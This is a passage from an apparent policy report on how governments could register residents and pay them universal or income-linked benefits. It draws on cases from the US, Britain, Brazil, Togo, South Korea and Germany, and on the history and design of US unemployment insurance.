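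The records can sit in one central register or in several linked ones. With a central register, officials have only one entry to correct when someone moves or dies, but if it fails or leaks, everything that depends on it is affected. Linked registers use the records departments already hold. Britain, for example, has separate numbers for health, tax returns, benefits, education and driving, and the health number itself comes from three different systems.

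The National Audit Office distinguishes three tasks that people often confuse. Verification confirms that a man is the John Smith he claims to be. Matching finds his record in a particular system, where he may appear as "Smith J." with a wrong reference number. Linking connects his records across departments. A digital identity helps mainly with verification, but a payment office with no central register would depend on matching and linking.

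A state can register people at birth or wait for them to apply. Registration at birth costs little because parents are already dealing with an official, and more than 90 per cent of American parents now request a Social Security number this way. But a country that registered only newborns from 2026 would have no adults on its list until 2044, and it would still miss immigrants. Applications reach adults at once, except those who lack documents or do not know that they should apply. Britain combines the two methods. It creates a National Insurance number, used for tax and benefits, for children whose parents claim Child Benefit, and everyone else has to apply. Most countries would need a one-off drive to register adults, then automatic registration of births and new arrivals.

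### Britain without a national digital identity

In September 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a digital identity that people would have to show to take a job. Full Fact's *16 October 2025 Gov Tracker* (2025) reports that a government source confirmed that people who were not working, such as retirees, would not need one. By January 2026, according to Full Fact's *Digital ID* (2026), newspapers were describing a U-turn on making it compulsory, although Starmer insisted that right-to-work checks would still be digital and mandatory. In March the government consulted on a voluntary version. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, abandoned the plan in July.

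The UK government's scrapped digital ID card scheme was projected to cost £1.8 billion over three years, and a petition against it drew nearly 3 million signatures, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). In *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, Dunlop and Rutter blame the way ministers made the policy as much as public hostility. Starmer's office had developed it in secret, without a budget and without explaining why employers who ignored paper documents would check digital ones. When the scheme ended, about 60 people were working on it and the technical work had not begun.

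The UK still has several separate login systems. GOV.UK One Login, which lets people prove their identity once and then use many government services, had more than 23 million users by September 2026 (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*). The health service's login has more than 45 million registered users, but the two systems do not connect. Dunlop and Rutter presume that One Login and a digital wallet for official documents will continue, and that right-to-work checks will still become digital. Officials can't tell from these user counts how many residents a payment could reach, because one person may hold several One Login accounts and people who never deal with the government online have none.

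The cancellation probably matters less for sharing income than the money and argument suggest. Neither version of Starmer's plan would have registered everyone, because the first left out people who were not working and the second was optional. The plan also kept personal data within departments, so a payment office would still have had to match records between them. The National Insurance system looks like a better place to start, because it already covers tax and benefits.

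### When a register is ready

The number of entries on a register is a poor measure of coverage. The United States had issued more than 450 million Social Security numbers by the end of 2008, a total that includes the dead. An office should compare the living people on its register with an independent count, such as a census. It should do this by age and district, because many people can be missing from one district even when the national average is good. A register with a million entries for a million residents also looks complete even if 30,000 entries are duplicates and 30,000 residents are missing.

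Officials can look for duplicates by closely investigating a sample, as the Americans did in the 1930s. On a list of 30 million people, the rate the Americans found would mean roughly a million extra payments every month. That is too many for a launch, though the office could withhold doubtful second payments while it checked them, as long as it kept making the first payments.

Addresses start to go out of date as soon as people give them. The United States could largely ignore this in 1936, since most Social Security cards went to workplaces. Even now, the Social Security Administration generally updates a person's details in its master file of numbers only when that person supplies new ones. To test its addresses, a payment office could write to a random sample of people and count the replies before it asks everyone for a bank account or another way to be paid. It should expect the fewest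 replies from people who move often and have little contact with officials.

The people missing from the register are the hardest to count, but many of them appear on another list, such as a school roll, a doctor's records or a register of births. Officials can compare these lists with the register and try to reach the people it has missed. Some will have no identity documents, but job centres run by Britain's benefits department can already accept another person's word for who a claimant is. The Marshall Islands could give latecomers in its queue a date for their first payment, but it could not do this for people who had never joined the queue.

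## Getting money to everyone on the register

Once people are on a register, the payment office still needs a way to pay each of them. An electronic payment usually starts as a line in a file, with a name, an amount and an account number. The office sends the file to the treasury or central bank, a clearing system passes each line to the recipient's bank, and that bank credits the account, typically within a day or two.

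If the office doesn't have a person's account number, it has to post a cheque or a prepaid card, which may never arrive if the person has moved. People without a bank account may have to pay a shop to cash the cheque. If the office has neither an account number nor a current address, it has to ask people to apply, and some never do.

### The American relief payments

The CARES Act, which became law on 27 March 2020, promised most American households a one-off payment during the pandemic. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax office, already had many people's bank details from their tax refunds, so it could pay them without an application. The Congressional Research Service's *Delivery of Economic Impact Payments (EIPs)* reports that the first payments went out 15 days after the law passed, compared with about 10 weeks for a similar payment in 2008. By 31 May the IRS had issued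 160.4 million payments totalling $269 billion, 75 per cent by direct deposit and 22 per cent by paper cheque. Another 3.7 million went out as prepaid debit cards.

A Brookings report (2021) found that the IRS needed almost four months to distribute 90 per cent of the payments, and that one eligible recipient in 20 was still waiting after six months. The 90 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the official count. If 160.4 million payments were less than 90 per cent of the total, the total was above 178 million. Brookings may have counted payments when they arrived rather than when the IRS issued them, or compared them with a larger eligible group. By either count, most people had their money within about ten weeks and several million waited far longer.

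The IRS was much faster when Congress approved another payment at the end of December 2020. It sent 77 per cent of the money in the first wave, up from 45 per cent in the spring, and passed 90 per cent in less than three weeks. The banks and clearing systems were much the same as nine months earlier, but the IRS now had the accounts and addresses it had collected for the first payment. The comparison makes the second round look somewhat better than it was, because the law required the IRS to stop sending payments in mid-January, and anyone it had missed had to claim the money on a tax return.

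Most of the people who were hard to reach had not filed a tax return. Americans with incomes below a threshold do not have to, and the Congressional Research Service (2020) estimated that 12 million of them needed to register for the payment. The IRS could pay some other non-filers automatically from the records of the Social Security Administration, the veterans' department and the railway pension board. It opened an online form for everyone else. By 31 July, 5.3 million people had used the form, and Keystone Newsroom, reporting on an official audit, calculated that at least 8.7 million others might still be unpaid. On those figures, fewer than four in ten of the people who needed the form had used it. The IRS did not announce letters to 8.9 million possible recipients until mid-September, almost six months after the law passed.

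Poor people waited longest for their stimulus payments. Holtzblatt, in *The IRS Delivered Economic Impact Payments In Record Time*, praises the overall delivery but says technical glitches do not fully explain why four in ten poor adults had not been paid by mid-to-late May. The figure comes from a survey of adults under 65, so it depends on what they knew about their family's payments. GAO, the federal audit office, reached a similar conclusion from other evidence. *Stimulus Checks* (2022), its report, lists non-filers, first-time filers, families of mixed immigration status and homeless people among those likely to have trouble getting the money on time.

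The monthly child tax credit of 2021 is closer to a basic income, because the IRS had to pay it repeatedly. It became law on 11 March, and the first payments went to about 35 million families on 15 July, 126 days later. Congress had set the July start, so the delay doesn't show how fast the IRS could have gone. The credit also required more information than a flat payment to adults, since officials had to know each child's age and which parent the child lived with. Once again, families who filed no tax return had to come forward. GAO found that the Treasury and the IRS had publicised both programmes widely but could do more to measure whether the publicity worked. A later government would therefore know which groups were hard to reach but have much less evidence about which methods had reached them.

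### Brazil, Togo and South Korea

Brazil and Togo had to reach many informal workers whose earnings did not appear in payroll records. Brazil's emergency aid became law on 2 April 2020, and the first payments went out a week later. Officials used an existing register of poor households to pay some people and let others apply through a phone app. A state-owned bank, Caixa, opened simple digital accounts for people who had none. The aid eventually went to about 68 million people, roughly a third of the population.

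Togo launched its Novissi scheme on 8 April 2020. People applied by dialling a short code on any mobile phone, software checked their details against the voter register, and successful applicants received the money in a phone account. Togo had recently updated the register, which helped the scheme start quickly, but people without a voter card could not use it. The early payments went mainly to informal workers in and around the capital, so the scheme is better evidence of how fast a state can pay people it can identify than of whether it could pay everyone.

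South Korea paid nearly its whole population in 2025, and everyone had to apply. Parliament passed the budget on 4 July and applications opened on 21 July. *South Korea kicks off US$10 billion coupon programme to spur spending* (Asia News Network, 2025) describes the scheme, which offered each person at least 150,000 won (a little over $100), whatever their income. The money came as "consumption coupons", credit to spend at local businesses before a deadline. Most people applied online, often through their bank card's issuer, and received the money the next day, according to *First Day of Application for Livelihood Recovery Consumption Coupons* (Financial News, 2025).

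Within a week, 39.67 million people had applied, 78.4 per cent of those expected to. Financial News' *78.4% of Consumption Coupons Applied in the First Week* (2025) notes that this was 24 percentage points higher than at the same stage of a similar payment in 2020 and 10 points higher than in 2021, so the country seems to have improved with practice. Officials also visited people who could not easily apply. Financial News' *Application Rate for Livelihood Recovery Consumption Coupons Exceeds 95% in 18 Days* (2025) reports that the share passed 95 per cent in 18 days. It had reached 98.96 per cent when applications closed in September.

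That still left 527,563 people who had not applied. Asia Business Daily's *33,000 Vulnerable Individuals Miss Out on Consumption Coupons* reports that about 33,000 of them were in vulnerable groups, mostly people on basic welfare benefits. The other 94 per cent may include people who were abroad or did not want the money, as well as people who needed help but were not on any welfare list. A second round that autumn, for about 45.67 million people, reached 97.5 per cent of them, according to Asia Business Daily's *97.5% Apply for Second Round of Consumer Coupons*, so more than a million people missed out even with recent practice.

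### Germany's missing account numbers

Germany has a tax number for every resident but few bank account numbers linked to them. The government that took office in December 2021 wanted a way to pay each resident a climate dividend, a flat sum to offset the cost of carbon pricing. At the end of 2022 parliament allowed the federal tax office to store a bank account alongside each person's tax number. By March 2025 officials had built a system, called the direct payment mechanism, that could use these links to send everyone the same amount. The government did not attach any payment to it, and no climate dividend followed.

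The Bundesregierung's *Aktueller Stand der Entwicklung des Direktauszahlungsmechanismus* (2026), the federal government's answer to questions from Green members of parliament, reports that in May 2026 the database held 85.9 million tax numbers for people whose main home was in Germany. Of these, 16.1 million, or 19 per cent, had a bank account attached. The other 69.9 million people could not be paid through the mechanism, because the rules require both a tax number and an account.

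Most of the accounts, 15.1 million, had come from the office that pays child benefit. People acting for themselves had supplied another 955,000. Banks can also send in account details if a customer asks, but the 791 banks that had done so had supplied only 16,289 accounts, or about 21 each.

The 19 per cent figure probably overstates the share of adults the government could pay. The answer describes the child benefit accounts as the way to pay minors, which suggests that most are attached to children's tax numbers. If all are, only about 1.4 per cent of the remaining residents had an account on file.

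The gap mattered in 2026, when an energy crisis raised fuel prices. The government cut the price of petrol until the end of June and proposed a tax-free bonus of up to €1,000 that employers could pay their staff. The bonus would not have helped people without an employer, and the upper house at first rejected it. The Green members cited press reports that ministers had avoided direct payments partly because they feared delays.

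Ministers expect people to supply their account numbers once there is money to collect. *Debatte um Direktauszahlungen* (Koch, 2026), an article in the newspaper taz, likewise predicts in its headline that everyone will come forward when money is on offer, but it also reports doubts about whether the mechanism will work. South Korea's experience supports the ministers, since almost everyone there applied within eight weeks, but most American non-filers had not used the online form four months after the law passed. Germany would be trying to reach its whole population, as South Korea was, so the first few weeks would probably go well, but the people left at the end would be more like the American non-filers.

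A rush could also strain the system. The finance ministry said it could handle up to 5 million applications a day, enough in theory to process 85 million in 17 days. South Koreans made an average of 5.7 million applications a day in their first week, although their country has about 35 million fewer people than Germany. The German government says it can add capacity, but that the time needed depends on buying and connecting equipment. It did not estimate how soon people would get their money after a law passed.

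Payments that vary with income are further off. In September 2026 Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht*, citing the Süddeutsche Zeitung, reported that the finance ministry wanted to use the 2026 annual tax act to let federal and state tax offices exchange the necessary data, so that such payments could begin in 2027. *Entscheidung über Jahressteuergesetz 2026 und Änderung der Abgabenordnung* (Leersch, 2026) announced a parliamentary vote on the act for 12 November. Even with the data exchange, officials would not automatically see much income from savings and shares, because banks tax it at source and people often leave it off their returns. This gap would grow if more income came from capital.

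The table compares how long the cases took. The shares are measured against different groups, and only the South Korean and German ones are shares of roughly the whole population.

| Payment | Law | First money | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US relief, first round | March 2020 | 15 days | 90% in almost 4 months, 95% in 6 months |
| US relief, second round | December 2020 | Within days | 90% in under 3 weeks |
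| US monthly child credit | March 2021 | 126 days | About 35 million families in the first month |
| Brazilian emergency aid | April 2020 | 7 days | About 68 million people in all |
| South Korean coupons | July 2025 | 18 days | 95% in 5 weeks, 99% in 10 weeks |
| German direct payments | December 2022 | None by May 2026 | 19% with an account on file after 41 months |

### Who should hold the account details

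A tax office is a natural choice to make payments because it deals with most working adults. But its records are only as recent as each person's last return or refund. People who lose their jobs to AI could fall below the filing threshold, leaving many more non-filers than there were in 2020.

Benefits agencies have records of people who are missing from tax records. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Aggressive State Outreach Can Help Reach the 12 Million Non-Filers* calculated that about 9 million of the non-filers who would not get payments automatically were in households receiving food aid or public health insurance, so state offices already had details that the IRS lacked. Black people made up 27 per cent of these 9 million, compared with 12 per cent of the population, so the failure to share records affected them disproportionately.

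Germany has begun to combine the two kinds of record for child benefit. The *Gesetz zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes* (2026), which the Bundestag, the lower house, passed in July, lets the child benefit office look for a parent's account number with the agencies that pay unemployment and basic income benefits if the tax database has none. A similar rule for the direct payment mechanism would add adults who already receive state money, without asking them to do anything. Pension offices would be an obvious next source. But more officials would be able to see people's bank details, and an error in one agency's records could send another agency's payment to the wrong account.

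Automatic payment and application work best together. Automatic payment reaches people who would not know to apply, but it relies on old information. Applications bring in current accounts and addresses, but they miss people who are ill, isolated or wary of officials. A government could pay everyone whose account it already has, then open applications for the rest. It could also ask people to confirm their accounts before any payment was due, which would spread the work over months and show how many people were still missing. Germany has chosen not to campaign for account numbers until it has a payment to make. That avoids bothering people about money they may never get, but it puts the largest registration effort in the middle of a crisis.

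### Faster payment systems and the end of paper cheques

Some reformers want the state to own more of the payment system. *From Public Money to Public Rails*, from PERI, a research institute at the University of Massachusetts, proposes a public network that would settle payments instantly at any hour and charge only what it costs to run. The proposal is modeled on Pix, which Brazil's central bank runs. The US Federal Reserve also has an instant system, FedNow, but banks can choose whether to join.

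PERI argues that millions of Americans waited weeks for relief money in 2020 because the payment system was slow and fragmented. The second relief round suggests that the payment system caused only a small part of the delay, because the IRS used much the same system but cut the time to reach 90 per cent of recipients from months to weeks. Brazil also began paying emergency aid seven months before it opened Pix, its instant payment system. Instant settlement can save a day or two on each payment, but the government still needs each recipient's account number.

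A public payment system could help more if it let the state pay people using an ID number instead of an account number. Pix users can register their tax number as an address for payments, and India can route benefits to whichever account a person has linked to Aadhaar. When people change banks, they update the link once and every agency can use it. Keeping fees low and admitting providers other than banks could also bring in people whom banks serve badly. A government that already has a reliable clearing system would probably gain more, at first, from collecting account details than from replacing the system.

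The United States is meanwhile giving up paper cheques, its main fallback. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Treasury to stop issuing them by the end of September that year, with exceptions for people who have no access to banking or electronic payments. Many recipients could easily switch. Brookings found that one American in ten had a bank account but received a relief cheque in 2020 only because the IRS did not know the account number.

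People without bank accounts can use a prepaid card, which saves them the fees that people paid to cheque cashers for more than 3 million of the 2020 relief cheques. But the card still has to be posted to the right address, and anyone who loses it needs a replacement before the rent is due. The exception for people without banking access is therefore important, though its value depends on how easily they can claim it. In the Marshall Islands, about 40 per cent of the first basic income payments were paper cheques, so a ban on cheques without such an exception would have stopped the scheme from reaching much of the population.

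### The last few per cent

If the United States could automatically pay 96 per cent of its 260 million adults, that would be a better start than in 2020, but it would still have to find 10.4 million people by other means. At $1,000 a month each, those people would be missing $10.4 billion every month.

An online form alone would not be enough. If it worked as well as the one for non-filers had by July 2020, about 6.5 million people would still be waiting after four months. Sharing records might leave 2.6 million waiting, if benefits offices knew three-quarters of the missing people, as they did with the non-filers, and had a working account or address for all of those. South Korea's final rate, applied to 260 million adults, would leave about 2.7 million. These estimates are rough, because the people an automatic system misses are likely to be harder to reach than the average South Korean.

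Finding people one at a time takes a lot of staff. If each official could settle ten cases a day, 10.4 million cases would need 1.04 million days of work. Finishing in three months would take about 19,000 people, and the government would have to recruit and train them first. Sharing records beforehand, so that only 2.6 million cases needed individual attention, would cut the number to fewer than 5,000 people.

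People who already receive a monthly payment can also stop getting it when their bank account closes or changes. If only one account in 200 closed or changed each month, about 1.2 million of the automatic payments would fail every month until someone corrected the details. The one-off payments of 2020 and 2025 did not have this problem. A payment office can send arrears once it finds the person, but someone living on the payment needs money for food and rent in the meantime. The office would therefore need local staff who could issue a temporary card or cash the same day.

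## Choosing who runs a benefit and how it is calculated

Besides a register and a way to pay, a benefit needs a formula for the amount and an organisation to apply it. When the United States set up unemployment insurance in 1935, it chose to have each state run its own scheme and base benefits on past wages. The main legal reason for using the states faded within about two years, but 53 agencies still run the schemes, one for each state plus the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands. In 2020 their computers limited what Congress could offer people who had lost their jobs.

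### Why Congress used the states

Baicker, Goldin and Katz's *A Distinctive System* (1998) traces the decision to have states run unemployment insurance mainly to fear of the Supreme Court. In early December 1934 the cabinet's Committee on Economic Security, under Frances Perkins, decided to recommend a single national scheme. Its technical advisers also wanted one, mainly so that workers could move freely between states. But the Attorney General's office kept warning that the federal government could raise the tax but might not have the power to spend it on benefits. Other cabinet departments lobbied against the plan, members of Congress seemed doubtful, and by the end of the month the committee had switched to a state-run system.

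Wisconsin, which had passed the country's first unemployment insurance law in 1932, offered a working model, and many of the committee's staff were experts on it. The economist John Commons, whose ideas lay behind the law, believed that employers could prevent many seasonal layoffs and would do so if layoffs cost them money. Wisconsin therefore gave each employer its own reserve account, and workers could claim only from their own employer's account. Paul Douglas, a Chicago economist who helped draft a rival bill for Ohio, thought employers had much less control over unemployment. He wanted to pool the money, partly because charging struggling firms more in a slump might bankrupt them. The 1935 Act let each state choose between employer accounts and a pooled fund.

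Baicker and her co-authors suspect that a bill passed a year or two later would have been quite different, because in 1937 the Court began to accept federal regulation of the economy. Canada's experience gives this view some support. Its 1935 unemployment insurance law was also struck down as unconstitutional, but Canada amended its constitution and passed a national scheme in 1940. It is harder to say whether Congress would have done the same. Arthur Altmeyer, who helped draft the American plan, thought President Roosevelt preferred on principle to have the states run it, while Perkins remembered him as open to almost anything.

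The same committee made old-age pensions national despite the same legal danger. A worker might contribute in several states over 40 years, and state schemes could not easily have kept track of those contributions. Unemployment insurance needed only a recent work record, so states could run it separately.

### The tax offset and experience rating

The federal government did not order the states to set up schemes, but it made refusing expensive. It had used the method before. After Florida abolished its estate tax, Congress imposed a federal one in 1926 and gave a credit to estates in states that had their own. The Court upheld that arrangement, and the 1935 Act copied it:

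1. Employers with eight or more workers owed a federal payroll tax of 1 per cent in 1936, 2 per cent in 1937 and 3 per cent from 1938.
2. If their state had an approved unemployment insurance law, they could claim a credit for up to nine-tenths of the federal tax.
3. The remaining tenth went to the federal government, which paid for administration.
4. If their state had no such law, they owed the full tax and their workers got no benefits.

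A firm with a $100,000 payroll in 1938 owed $3,000 in federal unemployment tax. If its state had an unemployment insurance scheme, $2,700 of that could go into the state's own benefit fund; otherwise, all of it would go to the federal government. A legislature that refused to create a scheme would therefore save its employers nothing. Every state had passed an unemployment insurance law by mid-1937, and the Supreme Court upheld the system that year by five votes to four.

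Experience rating, under which employers who lay off more people pay more tax, depends on the same credit. Once a state had built up enough reserves, it could charge some firms less than the standard rate, but only if the reduction reflected their record of layoffs. As Baicker and colleagues explain, most states measure that record with a reserve ratio:

Reserve ratio = (taxes the firm has paid − benefits its former workers have drawn) ÷ payroll

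Suppose two firms each have a $1 million payroll and have each paid in $100,000. Former workers of the first have drawn $20,000 in benefits, and former workers of the second $90,000. The remaining balances are 8 per cent and 1 per cent of payroll, so the state might charge the first firm 1 per cent of payroll and the second 5 per cent. Every state sets a maximum rate. A firm already paying it can lay off more people without paying more, and employers with fewer layoffs cover the difference.

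Experience rating gives employers a reason to avoid layoffs, but also to contest their former workers' claims or hire people who would never qualify. It would be especially bad at discouraging layoffs caused by automation. If the second firm replaced nine-tenths of its staff with software, the state might raise its rate to a maximum of, say, 6 per cent. The firm would then pay 6 per cent of its remaining $100,000 taxable payroll, or $6,000 a year, instead of the $50,000 it paid before.

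States also decided how much to pay, for how long and to whom. The schemes' designers expected claimants to find work again soon, and had concluded from British experience between the wars that unlimited benefits were dangerous. By the mid-1950s, states typically paid for up to 26 weeks. Macaluso (2026), in *What Unemployment Insurance Claims Can — and Cannot — Tell Us*, counts 16 states that now stop sooner, five of them after 12 weeks. The maximum weekly benefit ranges from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington state, according to *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up with the Rise in Unemployment* (2026) by the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers.

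Many of the cuts followed the recession of 2008. The Century Foundation, a think tank, explains that a recession empties a state's fund and employers then have to refill it through higher taxes, which legislators can limit by cutting benefits. Legislators can also leave benefits unchanged while inflation reduces their value. California's maximum benefit was $450 a week in 2008 and was still $450 in 2025.

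### The flat $600 of 2020

In March 2020, new unemployment claims rose within weeks from about 211,000 a week to more than 6 million. Congress wanted to replace more of people's lost pay than state benefits did, and many economists favoured replacing a larger share for everyone. According to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020), 47 Republican senators voted to cap benefits at each person's previous earnings, but states said they would need six to eight months to set up their systems to apply the cap.

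The states' own trade group gave a shorter estimate, expecting the reprogramming to take "four to 12 weeks or more", according to Bloomberg Law's *State Unemployment Officials Unite Against Wage-Replacement Plan*. Officials had an interest in avoiding a difficult job, so the longer figure may be exaggerated. But even four weeks was a long time for people with no pay, and half the states started the flat payment within 17 days of the law's enactment.

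RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020) points out that states already calculated each claimant's average weekly wage, so finding 85 per cent of it would have been simple. But many of their systems could not easily apply a new rate to everyone's benefit. Congress therefore added a flat $600 a week to every claim. This raised the average state benefit from $378 a week to $978, roughly the average wage.

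An average hides a lot here. The table compares two workers, with assumed state benefits.

| | Lower-paid worker | Higher-paid worker |
|---|---|---|
| Former weekly wage | $600 | $1,500 |
| State benefit | $300 | $500 |
| Replacement rate without a supplement | 50% | 33% |
| Benefit with the flat $600 | $900 | $1,100 |
| Replacement rate with the flat $600 | 150% | 73% |
| Supplement needed to reach 85% | $210 | $775 |

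*US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (2020), by Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra, first estimated that 68 per cent of eligible unemployed workers would, like the lower-paid worker, get more than they had earned, and that the median worker would get 134 per cent of previous earnings. The Senate Republican Policy Committee used these early figures against the supplement. The published version raised them to 76 per cent and 145 per cent.

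Senate Republicans worried that the $600 would lead people to turn down work, but the limited evidence from the first months did not show it discouraging employment, according to Boesch, Lim and Nunn (2021) in *What did and didn’t work in unemployment insurance during the pandemic*. The flat sum also directed more help to people with low pay. An 85 per cent rule would have given the higher-paid worker in the table more than three times as large a supplement as the lower-paid one. Some members of Congress might have chosen the flat sum anyway, but the limits of old software had largely settled the choice before they could debate it.

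Congress also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people and others who did not qualify for ordinary benefits. Payments took longer to start because states had to take applications from people they had no records for. Half the states needed more than 38 days to make a first payment. Texas took 16 days and Kentucky took 77.

Ordinary claims slowed down too. The federal standard is for states to make at least 87 per cent of first payments within about three weeks. In May 2020 Mississippi made only 20.7 per cent of them on time. A year later Rhode Island was paying 96 per cent on time and Ohio only 34 per cent, so a laid-off worker's chance of prompt payment still depended heavily on where she lived. Boesch and colleagues cite research linking each extra week of waiting to a 2.25 per cent fall in household spending.

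When the $600 expired that summer, President Trump tried to replace part of it with a new supplement, Lost Wages Assistance, announced on 8 August. Fewer than half the states had it running when the money ran out on 5 September, according to Evermore's NELP brief, *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* (2026).

The rush also attracted criminals. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraudulent payments totalled between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 per cent of all benefits paid. The Labor Department thought the estimate was probably too high. States had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments and recovered $1.2 billion. Fraud was especially bad in the programme for the self-employed, because no employer could confirm that the applicant had lost a job and, at first, states did not have to check. A payment for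 people out of work for years would have the same weakness, unless it was universal and states had to check only identity.

### New systems, half built

According to The Century Foundation, more than half of the states were still running unemployment insurance on mainframes about 50 years old during the pandemic. After the 2008 recession, California planned an 11-year replacement of its system, but it was still choosing a contractor in 2020. GAO looked at eight states in a separate July 2023 report, also called *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), and found that six had not finished modernising.

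Congress provided $2 billion for improvements in 2021 and took back half of it in 2023. States had completed 225 of about 600 projects by the end of 2024. In May 2025 the Labor Department cancelled the remaining grants and asked for the unspent money back. When asked why, it cited grants for "equitable access", which made up $219 million of the $780 million awarded to states. But many of those projects had already finished. The cancellation did more damage to $204 million in five-year grants for core computer systems, because states had been spending that money slowly.

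This account comes from people with a stake in it. Andrew Stettner and Michele Evermore, two of The Century Foundation's authors, had led the modernisation office, and Evermore also wrote the NELP brief. The dates and amounts are easy to check, but their view that the money was working is harder to test. The share of first payments made on time did recover from 57 per cent in late 2020 to 82 per cent in late 2024.

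*Unemployment Insurance Administrative Costs Study* (Needels, Hock and colleagues, 2026), written for the Labor Department, compared federal funding with what states spent on administration over 22 years. The average shortfall was only between 0.5 and 3.6 per cent, but that figure leaves out the cost of staff states never hired and systems they never bought. The timing of the funding was a bigger problem than the total, since funding exceeded costs in recessions and fell short between them, when agencies have time to prepare.

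States with more federal money relative to their costs tended to perform better, but states that spent more on computers did not, which Needels and colleagues call surprising. Perhaps the states with the worst systems had to spend the most on them. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that a large technology budget would have let Congress avoid the flat $600. About 49 per cent of administrative costs did not vary with the number of claims, so each of the 53 agencies has to pay for many things that a single agency could buy once.

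### More unemployed people, no more claims

Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of unemployed Americans rose from 6.87 million to 7.57 million, but the number drawing state benefits stayed at about 1.85 million. The National Employment Law Project blames state rules for much of the gap. During 2025, unemployment rose by 0.9 percentage points in both Oregon and Florida, but the number of people on benefits rose by 17.9 per cent in Oregon and fell by 12.8 per cent in Florida, which pays benefits for only 12 weeks.

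Macaluso, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, offers another explanation. Employers were laying off fewer people, so fewer started claiming benefits, while those already unemployed were taking longer to find work. The share of claimants leaving because their benefits had run out rose from 3.3 per cent in 2022 to 7.3 per cent in the year to June 2026. These people are no longer counted in the claims figures, even though they are still looking for work. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since slow hiring does most harm where benefits end soonest.

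The rise in unemployment has since reversed. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports an unemployment rate of 4 per cent in November and 181,000 new claims in a week, the fewest since 1969, though the Thanksgiving holiday held claims down. So 2025 was a small test that had little to do with mass layoffs.

Unemployment insurance misses many unemployed people, including some who have worked, and this weakness would matter if AI reduced hiring. It covered about 90 per cent of American workers by the mid-1990s, yet only 28 per cent of unemployed people were receiving it in 2019. Some had quit, worked too little or used up their weeks of benefits. Others never applied, and Equitable Growth cites official figures from 2022 showing that this was true of almost three-quarters of potentially eligible people.

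Evermore's brief argues that Congress should rebuild unemployment insurance now, along the lines bipartisan commissions recommended in 1980 and 1996, rather than add another emergency programme. Equitable Growth supports many of the same reforms but doubts they would be enough if AI permanently removed whole kinds of work. The disagreement is about how long people would be out of work. A better system could support someone through a year between jobs, but even generous benefits would eventually run out for someone who never found another job.

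### Why institutions resist change

The political scientist Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) gives the best-known explanation of why arrangements like this survive. Pierson borrows from economists who study why an inferior technology can keep its lead. Setting up an institution costs a lot, and switching to a better design doesn't recover the money. People then learn to use the institution and build other plans around it, so switching becomes less attractive each year, even if another choice would have been better at the start. Pierson thinks the effect is stronger in politics than in markets, because public institutions rarely face competitors and politicians seldom stay long enough to benefit from a slow reform.

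His earlier book, *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), adds that benefit programmes create groups that defend them. Pensioners who rely on a benefit will organise to protect it, and they notice a cut much more than taxpayers notice the saving.

Unemployment insurance fits the first part of this account better than the second. Lock-in has protected its state agencies and their separate tax systems, but legislators have cut its benefits. This is probably because most people are unemployed too briefly to form a lasting group, while employers pay the tax every year and so have good reason to stay organised. Not all of the 1930s structure lasted either, since every state that adopted Wisconsin-style reserve accounts eventually dropped them.

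Employer health insurance is a closer fit. During the Second World War the US government controlled wages but let employers offer insurance, so firms short of workers used it to attract them. The tax authorities did not tax it as pay, and Congress wrote the exemption into the tax code in 1954. Health insurance covered about a tenth of Americans in 1940 and more than half by the early 1950s. Roughly 150 million people now get it through an employer, and insurers, hospitals, unions and personnel departments are organised around it.

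The survival of employer insurance is weak evidence that it is hard to change, because people may keep it because they like it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 provided a better test by putting a tax on the most expensive employer plans from 2018. Many economists in both parties supported limiting the tax break for employer insurance, but employers and unions, often opponents, fought the tax together. Congress postponed it twice and repealed it in 2019, before it had raised any money. Reformers found it much easier to expand cover outside the employer system than to shrink that system. The same Act extended cover to millions of people without employer insurance by subsidising other policies and expanding Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes.

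### Two systems that governments replaced

Until 1974, American states ran means-tested aid for old, blind and disabled people, with federal help. In October 1972, President Nixon signed a law that moved these recipients to a federal programme, Supplemental Security Income, which began payments 14 months later, on 1 January 1974. The Social Security Administration took over about 3 million recipients from more than 1,300 state and local offices. Martha Derthick's *Agency Under Stress* (1990) describes a rough transition, with computer failures, crowded offices and many wrong payments.

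Pierson's account helps explain why this was possible. As with Medicare, the Social Security Administration could build on what it already had, so it had already paid much of the set-up cost. States were glad to hand over a large part of the bill, and Congress made them top up the federal payment so that existing recipients would not lose money.

But the same Congress rejected Nixon's plan for a federal minimum income for families with children, and states went on running family aid. Both plans faced similar administrative obstacles. The main difference was that legislators saw old and disabled people as unable to work, but argued bitterly about whether poor parents should have to. Pierson's mechanisms do little to explain this difference.

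Britain's approved societies are the harder case for him. From 1912 the state ran sickness insurance through friendly societies, trade unions and bodies set up by commercial insurers, which had lobbied hard to be included. All members paid the same contribution, but a society with healthier members built up a surplus and could offer extras such as dental treatment. A royal commission looked at this in 1926 and kept the societies. William Beveridge's 1942 report on social insurance recommended removing them from the state scheme. Parliament passed the law in 1946, and a national ministry took over in July 1948.

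By then the societies had 36 years of experience, their own staff and powerful allies, which should have protected them but did not. The war had changed what voters expected of the state, and the 1945 election gave Labour a large majority. The interests of the societies and their members had also diverged. Most members stood to gain from a uniform national benefit, and the insurers kept their profitable private business, which Beveridge had wanted the state to take over.

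In both cases, the people drawing benefits were protected and a national body was ready to pay them. Employer health insurance had neither advantage, because millions of people feared that any replacement would be worse. These two conditions seem to be a better guide than a system's age to whether it can change. However, the evidence is only two cases, and the change in Britain also needed a world war.

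### Which choices are hardest to reverse

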